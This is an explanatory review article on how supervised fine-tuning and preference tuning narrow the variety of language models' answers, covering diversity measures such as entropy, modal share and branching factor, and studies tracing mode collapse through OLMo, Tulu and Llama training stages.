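# Preference tuning, repeated answers and the predictability of language models

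## What does it mean for a model's repeated samples to agree?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Companies first train the model to predict huge quantities of existing text, then train it further to act as an assistant. Part of this later training is preference tuning, in which the model learns from judgments of which of two or more answers is better. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that models tuned in this way give much less varied answers to a given prompt than models that have only learned to imitate example answers. This raises three separate questions: how large the effect is, where it comes from, and whether it helps an outsider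 predict a model's choices. All three depend on what counts as agreement between two answers, which is not obvious.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. The program computes the probabilities for the next token, draws one at random in proportion to them, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the answer. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different answers. Each draw also changes the probabilities for everything after it, so one unusual word early on can lead to a quite different answer. A sample is one answer drawn in a fresh conversation, because earlier answers in the same conversation would affect the probabilities of later ones.

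A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before each draw. The program raises every probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If three candidate words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 raises the most likely word to 78% and lowers the least likely to 2%, while a temperature of 2 lowers the most likely to 47%. The words stay in the same order of likelihood in each case. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely token.

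Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, give an example with whole sentences. Their text generator finished a short story about a man who sees a fire next door and calls the authorities. At temperature 0.25, four of its five endings were "It was a fire." At 0.8, two of the five were. At 1.1 the endings were more varied, but one of them, "It turned out to be a mechanic," made less sense.

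Experimenters outside the companies do not always control the temperature. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) requested temperature 0 from 105 models through a commercial service that passes prompts on to their hosts. For 47 of them, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, the answers varied about as much as before. In such cases, an outsider measures the agreement of the product as its provider serves it.

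### From base model to assistant

A base model has only learned to predict text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, since documents of both kinds exist. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers, which makes an answer the normal continuation. Preference tuning usually comes next.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the SFT stage, which used some 13,000 prompts. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to a prompt from best to worst. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings so that it could score any new answer. In the last stage, the language model produced answers, the reward model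 scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more probable. A term called the KL penalty penalized the language model for moving away from the SFT model, which here served as the reference model. The weight of this penalty is written β.

This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, so the reward model learned something like an average of their preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the other main form of preference tuning, skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Developers may then add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. All training after the base model is called post-training.

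Current practice departs from this outline in two ways. First, preference tuning does not always involve human raters. One example is *Olmo 3*, an open family of models much used in research on this subject. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs simply treat an answer from a large model (Qwen3-32B) as better than one from a much smaller model (Qwen3-0.6B), and a GPT model judged another 125,000. Any explanation of repetitive answers that appeals to human taste has to account for such data. Second, base models are not always pure text predictors. The developers' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes mixing instructions and worked-out reasoning into the later part of base training because this improved the base model's scores.

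### Agreement with itself, across wordings and with other models

A model may give the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. It may also give the same answer when the prompt is reworded. Different models may also agree with each other. Researchers sometimes use "homogeneity" for any of these, but a model can have one kind of agreement without the others.

A model's repeated samples can agree with one another but differ from most other models' answers. In Parikh's census, for example, Claude Fable 5 named gouda all eight times it was asked for a cheese, an answer the other models rarely gave.

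Two prompts that mean nearly the same thing can produce very different distributions of answers. When Parikh asked models to name a gemstone, 30% of the pooled answers were diamond, 27% were sapphire and 21% were ruby. In a rerun on 44 of the models, the prompt asked for "a precious stone" instead, and 88% of the answers were diamond.

Kirk and colleagues measure something related to agreement across wordings, but looser. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Per-input diversity is the variety among the 16 answers to one prompt, averaged over the prompts. Across-input diversity is the variety within a set containing one answer to each prompt. Since the prompts ask for different things, low across-input diversity suggests that the model answers in a similar style whatever the request.

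Pooled figures need some care for the same reason. If half of all answers from a group of models are "oak", each model may answer "oak" half the time, or half of the models may always answer "oak" and the other half never. In the second case, though, anyone who knows which model is answering can predict whether it will answer "oak".

### Modal share and entropy

For short answers, the modal share measures how far samples agree. It is the fraction of samples that give the modal answer, which is the most frequent one. A person who always guesses the modal answer will be right for that fraction of the samples.

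Entropy takes all the answers into account. An answer with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so an answer that comes up half the time carries one bit and one that comes up one time in eight carries three. Entropy is the average surprise per sample, H = −Σ p log₂ p. It is zero when every sample is the same and highest when all the answers are equally common.

Suppose someone repeatedly asks a model to name one of the five Great Lakes of North America. The shares below are invented to illustrate the same model's answers before and after training that narrows its range of answers.

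| Answer | Share before | Bits contributed | Share after | Bits contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | 30% | 0.521 | 90% | 0.137 |
| Michigan | 25% | 0.500 | 4% | 0.186 |
| Erie | 20% | 0.464 | 3% | 0.152 |
| Huron | 15% | 0.411 | 2% | 0.113 |
| Ontario | 10% | 0.332 | 1% | 0.066 |
| **Entropy** | | **2.228** | | **0.654** |

The modal share rises from 30% to 90%. Entropy falls from 2.23 bits to 0.65, where the maximum for five answers is 2.32. The chance that two fresh samples name the same lake rises from about 22% to 81%. All five lakes remain possible, and the model still answers "Ontario" in about one sample in a hundred.

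Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of answers, which is the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy. Here it drops from 4.7 to 1.6. The effective number is easy to picture but can mislead on its own. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had another model label what each response compared time to. Among the 617 responses that settled on a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river and the rest were scattered across rarer images, which gave an effective number of 1.86. Two equally common comparisons would give a similar effective number, 2, but a modal share of only 50%, so it makes sense to report both numbers.

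Both measures also depend on the number of samples. The entropy measured from eight samples cannot exceed three bits, however varied the model's answers are. A model whose true modal share is 70% will still give its modal answer in all eight samples about 6% of the time.

### Longer answers

Counting identical answers doesn't work when the answers are a paragraph or longer. Two samples of a long story will almost never match word for word, so nearly every sample would count as a new answer and the entropy would almost always be at its maximum. Researchers have several ways to score partial similarity instead.

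The simplest measure takes all the runs of one to five consecutive words in a set of answers and computes what proportion of them are distinct, usually with a correction for length. Embedding measures use a second network to turn each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then average the similarity over all pairs of answers. Contradiction tests use a network trained to classify whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and they score a set as more diverse when its answers contradict each other more.

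The Vendi score extends the effective number of answers to cases where answers can be partly similar. It is calculated by taking the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between all pairs of answers, scaling them to sum to one and taking the exponential of their entropy. With 16 samples, the score is 1 if all are identical and 16 if no two are at all similar. Another approach sorts long answers into groups and then counts the groups. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) clusters answers with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the clusters. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) includes a score that counts functionally different answers, using a classifier trained on human judgments of which answers are equivalent.

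These measures often disagree, mainly because wording and content can vary separately. Tevet and Berant illustrate this with two sets of replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" The wording varies in both sets, but the content varies only in the first. The first set runs from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?" The second contains "Not much," "It was pretty dull" and three more ways of saying that nothing happened.

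To test which measures can distinguish different content from different wording, Tevet and Berant had crowd workers write five replies with different content and then rephrase one of them five times. For completions of three-word prompts, the proportion of distinct word sequences told the two kinds of set apart with 68% accuracy at best, where guessing would give 50%. An embedding measure reached 81% and human raters 89%. Word sequences were very good at detecting changes in temperature, however, and did better than the human raters. Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mostly changes form rather than content, although they tested only GPT-2 and other models of its time. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) also found that content-based measures were more reliable and that they agreed little with form-based ones. It adds that a random collection of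 sentences looks very diverse, so a diversity score means little without a check on quality.

These measures can disagree enough to reverse a conclusion. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the Olmo 3 models through their training stages. On creative-writing prompts, the word-sequence diversity score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final reasoning version, while the embedding diversity score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The final model's wording was therefore more varied, although its stories were more alike. The stories still differed in what they asserted, since the final model scored 1.12 on the contradiction test, where a score above 1 means that the answers contradict each other more than they imply each other.

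Embedding measures, the usual choice for comparing content, can overstate agreement because answers to the same prompt share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format. Schaeffer and colleagues examined a published result that had treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. They found that between 20% and 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also passed that threshold. Pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which the published result had used as its baseline, typically scored about 0.11.

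The Vendi score has the same problem. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) notes that the score's absolute value depends on the embedding model and the similarity function. Some researchers compute it from overlapping word sequences, in which case it measures wording. Vendi scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

### One-word answers

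Exact matching of one-word answers avoids much of this trouble. Parikh sent each model 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only," eight times each, and counted the answers after merging plurals and spelling variants. The result does not depend on a second network's measure of similarity, and one-word answers can hardly vary in form without also varying in content. In a pilot with free-form answers, an embedding measure had identified Ernie 4.5 as the clearest outlier in content. Inspection showed that the distance came from its wordiness and formatting, and with one-word answers Ernie was in the more conventional half of the models.

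The one-word rule might produce the agreement, so Parikh repeated the prompts without it and recorded the first definite answer in each reply. Oak made up 94% of the answers for a tree with the rule and 95% without it, and blue made up 81% and 77% of the answers for a color. Names of people were an exception. Picasso was the most common painter under the rule, with 59%, but van Gogh was the most common when the models could write freely, perhaps because "Picasso" is a more natural one-word answer. The method also doesn't measure tone, style or the structure of an argument, so studies of essays and stories still have to use the less certain measures.

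## Do preference-tuned models repeat themselves more than their base models?

The belief that human feedback makes language models repetitive owes much to a 2022 post by Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Janus borrowed the term "mode collapse" from work on image generators, some of which produce only a few kinds of picture even when their training images are varied. The post described something similar in text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Even at temperature 1, the model's answers to some prompts barely differed, and many of their tokens had probabilities above 99%.

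### A favorite random number

When Janus asked davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model, for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. The instruction-following model put much more probability on 97 than on any other number. Its most likely number usually stayed the same when the prompt was reworded slightly, but often changed when the prompt was quite different. That number was usually 97, 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10% to about 70%.

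People are bad at inventing random numbers too, so the model might have been imitating a person. To rule this out, Janus tried prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. The model still favored one number, the highest on the die. Its answers were spread fairly evenly, however, when the prompt was laid out as a Python programming session.

Raising the temperature did not restore the missing variety either. On a prompt asking whether bugs are real, a temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before the answers became usefully different. The favored tokens were so much more likely than the others that flattening the distribution enough to admit reasonable alternatives also admitted absurd ones.

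Janus wrongly attributed all this to RLHF, both in the post and in its original title. According to documentation that OpenAI published later that year, text-davinci-002 was trained by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Human judgment had therefore selected some of the examples, but the model had not been trained by reinforcement learning to score highly on a reward model. Janus added a correction and kept the observations. The comparison also used the wrong base model, since text-davinci-002 was probably built on a later one, code-davinci-002. However, Janus reported that the two base models gave very similar random numbers.

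Researchers at Conjecture published a reply in 2023, after OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, which, unlike text-davinci-002, was trained with RLHF. They compared the entropy of random numbers from the base model code-davinci-002, the fine-tuned text-davinci-002 and the RLHF model. The RLHF model's answers did not collapse onto 97. Across four prompts, two from Janus's post and two imitating computer sessions, no model consistently had the highest or lowest entropy. On a fifth prompt, the base model had the lowest.

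The reply also gave a theoretical reason to doubt that RLHF is worse than fine-tuning in this respect. The KL penalty keeps an RLHF model close to its reference model, and two distributions that are close in this sense cannot differ much in entropy. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. The Conjecture researchers acknowledged that their bound might be too loose to matter in practice. They also added a note when OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 appeared, because it described an RLHF model with lower entropy than its base model on test questions, the kind of case they had failed to find.

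A handful of prompts about numbers could not answer the question, and one reader objected that next-token entropy might be the wrong measure. The objection drew on an anecdote that Janus had heard from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. A model at OpenAI, trained too hard to produce positive text, ended every story with a wedding party, whatever the story was about. Such a model's entropy may look normal at each token even though every sample ends the same way, so an experimenter has to compare whole answers to detect the repetition.

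### Summaries before and after RLHF

Kirk and colleagues compared SFT and RLHF versions of the same model under controlled conditions. Starting from LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion parameters, they trained both versions to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit. They trained the SFT version on about 120,000 posts with summaries, and a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward model to turn the SFT version into the RLHF version. Because the same people trained both versions on known data, the experiment isolates the effect of this last step, which a comparison of commercial models cannot do.

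For a given post, the RLHF model's 16 summaries were much less varied than the SFT model's, measured by word sequences and by embeddings. The contradiction test showed no meaningful difference. Across different posts, the RLHF model's summaries were only slightly less varied, which Kirk and colleagues took as evidence for Janus's suspicion that tuned models drift toward one style whatever the prompt. The pattern also held for several sizes of OPT, a second family of base models.

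As a control for the variety across posts, they drew 16 summaries from the SFT model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, without training the model further. These summaries were at least about as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries on the first two measures. The reward model's scoring alone therefore does not explain the drift toward one style, and something in the reinforcement learning has to contribute.

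Kirk and colleagues also ran initial diversity tests on models that follow general instructions and saw no meaningful differences between SFT and RLHF. They suspected that their measures were at fault, because these suit single sentences better than long answers, and noted that RLHF models write longer answers, which distorts most diversity scores. That explanation is plausible, but the effect remained undemonstrated for the kind of model that most people use. A heavier KL penalty reduced the variety of the RLHF model's summaries for a given post and made them worse, even though it should have kept the model nearer to the more varied SFT model, much as the Conjecture reply had argued.

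### Whole sentences in common

A year later, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) provided the missing evidence on long answers in *Predicting vs. Acting*. They took 80 short prompts of the kind people give to assistants, such as a request to explain the differences between Python and JavaScript, and drew 100 answers to each from base models and from RLHF models built on them. The main comparison used Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters.

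The researchers anticipated the objection that a tuned model is simply less diverse overall, so they sampled more narrowly from the base model. Both models used nucleus sampling, which draws each token only from the likeliest candidates, but the base model's candidates covered 70% of the probability and the RLHF model's covered 90%. At these settings, the two models produced about the same proportion of distinct word sequences.

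The RLHF model's answers still had far more text in common. On average, 60 of its 100 answers to a prompt contained the same ten-word sequence, almost twice as many as for the base model. A quarter shared a sequence of 25 words, about the length of a sentence. Li and colleagues then lined up the answers with software that biologists use to align genetic sequences, and found that the shared passages came in the same order in each answer. They call these passages anchor spans, and the answers differed mostly in the text between them. The overlap was greatest at the beginning and the end, so answers that differed in the middle tended to become similar again, as in the story of the wedding parties.

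An overall count of distinct word sequences can miss this because it doesn't distinguish scattered repetition from a common skeleton. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell give a much smaller example of such a skeleton in their presentation of *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They show three sampled stories about a doctor and a close relative. The relatives and the wording vary, but all three doctors are called Dr. Amelia.

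Li and colleagues also measured the probability that models gave to their most likely next token. It averaged nearly 90% when an RLHF model continued its own writing, and well below 70% for base models, on both their own writing and human writing. On human writing, however, the RLHF models were slightly less certain than the base models, in that they gave a non-negligible probability to more tokens. They also predicted human text worse, including transcripts of conversations with assistants, and further training on the same kinds of text did not close the gap. The RLHF models' high confidence was therefore specific to text they had generated themselves.

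Li and colleagues suggest that training produces such paths because they work as an outline. A model that reliably reaches certain sentences can plan a long answer around them. In support, they show that a simple classifier can predict upcoming tokens from a model's internal activity better for the RLHF model than for the base model. The classifier would also do better if the text were merely more repetitive, so this finding does not establish that the model plans. A more telling result is that the base model's internal activity was better for predicting the RLHF model's text than the RLHF model's activity was for predicting the base model's text. That fits the idea that preference tuning confines a model to part of what its base model could already write.

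### Fewer plausible next words

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures how much narrower the choice becomes at each step, using a quantity called the branching factor. This is the effective number of answers applied to single tokens, calculated from the average entropy per token. Because the choices multiply, a model with branching factor B has effectively Bᴺ ways to write a text of N tokens.

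The researchers drew 50 answers per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, on tasks that ranged from exam questions to news and stories. The base models' branching factor, or effective number of choices, was usually two to five times that of the tuned models. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where tuning could reduce the branching factor from 12 to 1.2, or the entropy from about 3.6 bits to less than 0.3. Tuning affected the branching factor more than the model's size, its generation or the amount of information in the prompt did. The gap was smallest in another family, OLMo 2, so its size varies between model families.

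Part of the narrowing does not come from tuning. In both base and tuned models, the branching factor tends to fall as an answer grows longer, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's answer with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor rose sharply, then declined again as the model added its own text. A model's own text narrows its options, and tuning lowers the branching factor from which this decline starts. Comparing a base model's short answers with an assistant's long ones can therefore mix up the two effects. Yang and colleagues avoid this by also plotting the branching factor at each position in the answer.

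If a tuned model has few plausible next tokens, the sampling settings should affect its answers less. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under conservative settings (temperature 0.6, with the least likely tokens excluded) and under free sampling (temperature 1, with no tokens excluded).

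| Model | Conservative sampling | Free sampling | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0 | 63.5 | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 78.5 | 75.9 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0 | 37.0 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 63.0 | 50.5 | 20% |

The tuned model loses less than its base model in both pairs. Yang and colleagues put the tuned models' loss at under 10%, which is true of the large model but clearly not of the small one. A tuned 8B model's output still varies enough for an unlucky token to spoil its reasoning.

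Small differences in branching factor compound with each token. Under the conservative settings, the large base model had a branching factor of 1.31 and its tuned version had one of 1.28. Over 100 tokens, that difference would give the base model about ten times as many effective continuations.

Yang and colleagues think that tuning mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already contains, by making it open with phrases such as "Sure." They tested this by having the base Llama 3 70B write answers while a small tuned model supplied a single word wherever the base model's next word was uncertain. Most of the supplied words came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped after them. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that the RLHF model's text lies within the base model's range. The design makes some drop likely in any case, because the tuned model supplied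 words exactly where the base model had the most options.

### Why 7?

A low branching factor does not show which answer a model favors, or whether it should favor that answer. Random numbers are a good test of both because the correct distribution is known. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) revisited Janus's experiment with open models whose training is much better documented. They told each model to generate a random integer "uniformly between 0 and 10" and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. A perfect random source would produce each of the 11 numbers about 136 times.

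All the models were built on the Llama 3.1 base model, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. One tuned version was Meta's own Llama-Instruct. The other three came from Tulu 3, an open training recipe. Of these, one had only SFT, one had SFT and DPO, and one had the full recipe, which ends with reinforcement learning.

The base models were not perfectly uniform, but the tuned models were at least about ten times further from uniform on a standard statistical measure. The tuned models tended to answer 7, and Llama-Instruct did so most of the time. The version with only SFT was the least skewed of the four. Larger models did worse than smaller ones, base models included. The skew also persisted when West and Potts used temperature to adjust for the difference in entropy.

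People asked to name a random number also favor 7, a habit psychologists documented in the 1970s. A base model trained on human writing could pick up the same preference, and 7 was also the base models' most frequent answer, though by a much smaller margin than in the tuned models. West and Potts infer that the bias may begin in the base model and that tuning exaggerates it, turning a slight preference into a nearly constant one.

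Janus's observations fit this account less well. On the first prompt, text-davinci-002 favored 97 while the base model leaned toward 42, and Janus saw little relation between the two models' rankings of the numbers. The training and the range of numbers both differed, so the two results need not conflict. Still, a base model's most frequent answer does not reliably predict its tuned version's answer.

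Models looked much more random when West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once. At 70 billion parameters, the three Tulu models even came closer to equal frequencies than the base model, but they did so by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from 11 numbers typically contain three repeats, and only about one sequence in 650 contains none. The base models also produced three repeats most often, while every tuned model most often produced none. People make the same mistake because repeated numbers don't look random to them. A model whose fresh samples nearly all agree can therefore give varied answers within one conversation, where its earlier answers are part of the input. This variety is itself predictable, because after nine different numbers the tenth will probably be one of the two left.

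### Differences between simulated people

Some social scientists hope to use language models as stand-ins for human subjects. They care less about how much the answers vary than about how the variation is structured. In a real population, one person's answers resemble each other more than they resemble other people's. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether models reproduce this pattern. They used five pairs of models, each model with 7 billion parameters, and simulated different people by raising the temperature or by adding text to the prompt, such as a description of someone's age, home town and job.

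In one task, 150 simulated subjects each gave two colors for each of 199 words. The diversity score measures how much the variation between subjects differs from the variation within a subject. Humans scored 15.8, and every model scored far lower. Preference tuning reduced the score by about 0.5 on average, a statistically clear drop but a small one compared with the gap between any of the models and humans. In the other task, subjects judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third, and a statistical model estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. Tuning lowered this probability by about 8 percentage points. For humans, it rose from 43% for animals to 69% for politicians, but the models showed no such rise.

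One exception was Gemma, Google's open model, whose tuned version was not consistently less diverse than its counterpart. Also, two simulated subjects chosen at random agreed on the similarity questions no more often than two people do, although the variation in their answers was closer to noise than to differences of opinion. Preference tuning can therefore reduce one kind of diversity without making individual samples agree.

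The study provides less evidence about base models than its design suggests. Only one of the five pairs contained a true base model, Llama 2, and Murthy and colleagues had to leave it out of both tasks because so many of its answers were unusable. In the remaining pairs, the model without preference tuning had already learned to follow instructions, and one of these models, Openchat, had also gone through some reinforcement learning. The study therefore measured the further effect of preference tuning on models that already followed instructions.

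### What lies between a base model and an assistant

Results throughout this literature also depend on which models are compared. Kirk and colleagues compared SFT with RLHF, so their result covers only the last step and doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed. Slocum and colleagues cite it as evidence that SFT models do not lose diversity, but it cannot support that claim because the SFT model was the baseline. West and Potts included the base model and found that the version with only SFT was already much less random than the base model.

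Comparisons that begin with the base model have the opposite weakness, because they combine the effects of several training steps. Llama 3.1 becomes Llama-Instruct through SFT, DPO and a step in which the developer samples many answers and keeps the best for further training. If the finished assistant answers 7 and the base model does not, any of these steps, or the data used in one of them, could be responsible. Yang and colleagues point out that developers often run the steps in alternating rounds and seldom release the intermediate models. Where intermediate models are available, the largest drop in variety sometimes comes from SFT and sometimes from preference tuning. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds that the two steps affect the variety of next tokens and the variety of whole answers differently, so the choice of measure can change which step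 appears responsible.

Comparisons between base and tuned models usually change the prompt as well as the model. Yang and colleagues, like West and Potts, gave each tuned model its request in the chat format it had learned in training, but a base model has no such format. A bare request could appear in many kinds of document, and some of the variety in a base model's answers comes from that ambiguity. A few worked examples in the prompt might remove the ambiguity without any further training.

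Some of the variety also comes from invalid answers. West and Potts discarded malformed numbers, which were a small share of every model's answers, but Murthy and colleagues dropped a base model because it produced too many invalid answers to analyze. Because nonsense also raises a diversity score, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* measures diversity only among outputs that meet a standard of quality. It confirms that preference-tuned models vary less in vocabulary and sentence structure, but describes its results as counterintuitive when quality is taken into account.

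## Which training stage narrows the answers, and are only errors lost?

Most of the evidence on separate training stages comes from three recipes whose developers released the intermediate models: OLMo (several versions), Tulu 3, and Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. Five studies from 2026 used these models to find out which stage reduces variety. Most of them attribute the loss to SFT, and one attributes it to DPO. Several also find that the preferences that later dominate were already present in the base model.

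### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters: the base model and 12 models trained from it. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both kinds went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6, on 15 tasks that included mathematics, code, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. They removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring, so the results concern only the final answers.

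The table shows how embedding diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The two finished assistants kept similar amounts of the base model's variety but lost the rest at different points. The 38% loss in the Instruct row is a net figure, because the developers started Instruct SFT from the Think model after its own SFT stage, when it had already lost 62%. The second round of SFT made the answers more varied, recovering about 40% of the lost diversity on the median task.

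SFT for the Think models used about 2.3 million worked answers from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. SFT for the Instruct models used about 2.2 million examples from a broader mixture, including answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Karouzos and colleagues argue that two related teachers cover only a small part of the range of possible answers, and that a model trained to imitate them ends up giving answers from that part. After SFT, the Think model's answers were less varied than the Instruct model's on all 15 tasks. Their variety fell most, by just under 80%, on contested values and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

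The model's state after SFT also helps explain why DPO removed 23% in one case and 4% in the other. Both DPO stages used the same pool of prompts, but when a model's answers already agree, it distinguishes little between the preferred and rejected answers, and DPO has little variety left to remove.

This is good evidence that SFT data matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. The two rounds of SFT also started from different models, and only the second included examples of calling outside software. Karouzos and colleagues claim only that where the loss occurs varies with the data. Showing that the number of teachers causes this variation would require repeating the training with only that number changed.

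They did rule out one alternative explanation, that writing out the reasoning makes the answers more alike. They made the Think models answer immediately by supplying an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 32% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Diversity hardly changed on any task, although stories became slightly more varied.

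The RL-Zero models show that reinforcement learning does not have to narrow a model much, but they also learned much less. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for the finished Think model. The amount of narrowing also depended on the reward. Models rewarded for code that passes tests kept 88% of the base model's diversity, and models rewarded for following instructions kept 99%. On GSM8K, the Instruct model lost a further 37% of the base model's diversity during reinforcement learning, probably because the reward kept favoring one standard way to solve each problem.

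### One-word answers at each stage

Parikh took the same approach with one-word answers. Each checkpoint answered the 96 census prompts 20 times. The table gives the average entropy of the answers in bits.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

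In the 32B model, SFT reduced the variety of answers from the equivalent of nine equally common choices to about two and a half. This accounts for 88% of the total fall in entropy, and DPO accounts for another 10%. In the 7B model, SFT accounts for 73% and DPO for 24%. In Tulu 3, DPO made almost no difference, and the final stage slightly increased the variety.

Parikh gave the base models the prompts as raw text to continue, so some of the drop at SFT reflects learning to answer at all. To avoid this problem, Parikh took about six of the most common answers in each category, pooled across the models in the census, and measured the probability each checkpoint assigned to them. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. SFT did not raise this figure, but in the 32B model it raised the most common answer's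 share of the probability among these candidates from 44% to 58%. On this evidence, SFT mostly strengthened preferences the base model already had.

One favorite answer does seem to have come from SFT. When asked to pick any word, the 32B base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After SFT, it gave that answer 14% of the time, more often than any other word. DPO then reduced the figure to 7%, and reinforcement learning to 2%. "Serendipity" appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. In some of those examples, the model uses an invented tool that returns random words, and the tool returns "serendipity" most often. Parikh treats the connection as a correlation, since nobody has retrained the model without those examples.

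### Preferences already in the base model

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested more directly whether SFT creates such preferences or they already exist before it. They first had OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, after SFT and after each later stage. The answers were already very similar after SFT, and later stages increased the similarity only modestly. Nearly the same requests produced the most uniform answers after SFT and after the final stage. This comparison left out the base models, so it cannot show how much of the similarity SFT added.

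The researchers then ran SFT themselves on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used 950 general examples, plus 30 metaphors to teach the model the format "[topic] is a [image]". None of the metaphors were about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, and none used an image that the model seemed likely to prefer for those topics. When asked for metaphors about the five topics, the trained model still had a favorite image for all of them except hope, where its metaphors were more varied.

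Next, the researchers added one metaphor per topic to the training data and trained the model again. The effect depended on how common the added image had been before:

- If it was already the model's favorite, it appeared in 48% to 92% of the new answers.
- If it had been the sixth most common, it appeared in 1% to 12%.
- If it was a food the model had never used, such as a sandwich for time, the model failed to pick it up. It went on comparing time to a river in 48% of its answers.

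Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their follow-up weakens the claim that it can't introduce one, because the model did learn the implausible metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times. Seven examples are less than 1% of this training set, and a set with millions of examples could contain far more repetitions. The experiment does show that SFT can amplify a preference the base model already has with much less repetition than it takes to introduce a new one.

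Their last experiment involved no training. Three base models completed the phrase "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" in many different ways. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the phrase, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, and OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. An opening that suggests an assistant therefore removes much of a bare prompt's ambiguity, and with it much of the variety in a base model's answers.

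However, the base model's most likely answer is not always the finished assistant's. Recent base models have also probably been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, which the developers of Olmo 3 add on purpose. Fortier and colleagues suggest that this is why Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to converge. A base model's apparent preference may therefore come partly from the output of earlier assistants rather than from ordinary human text.

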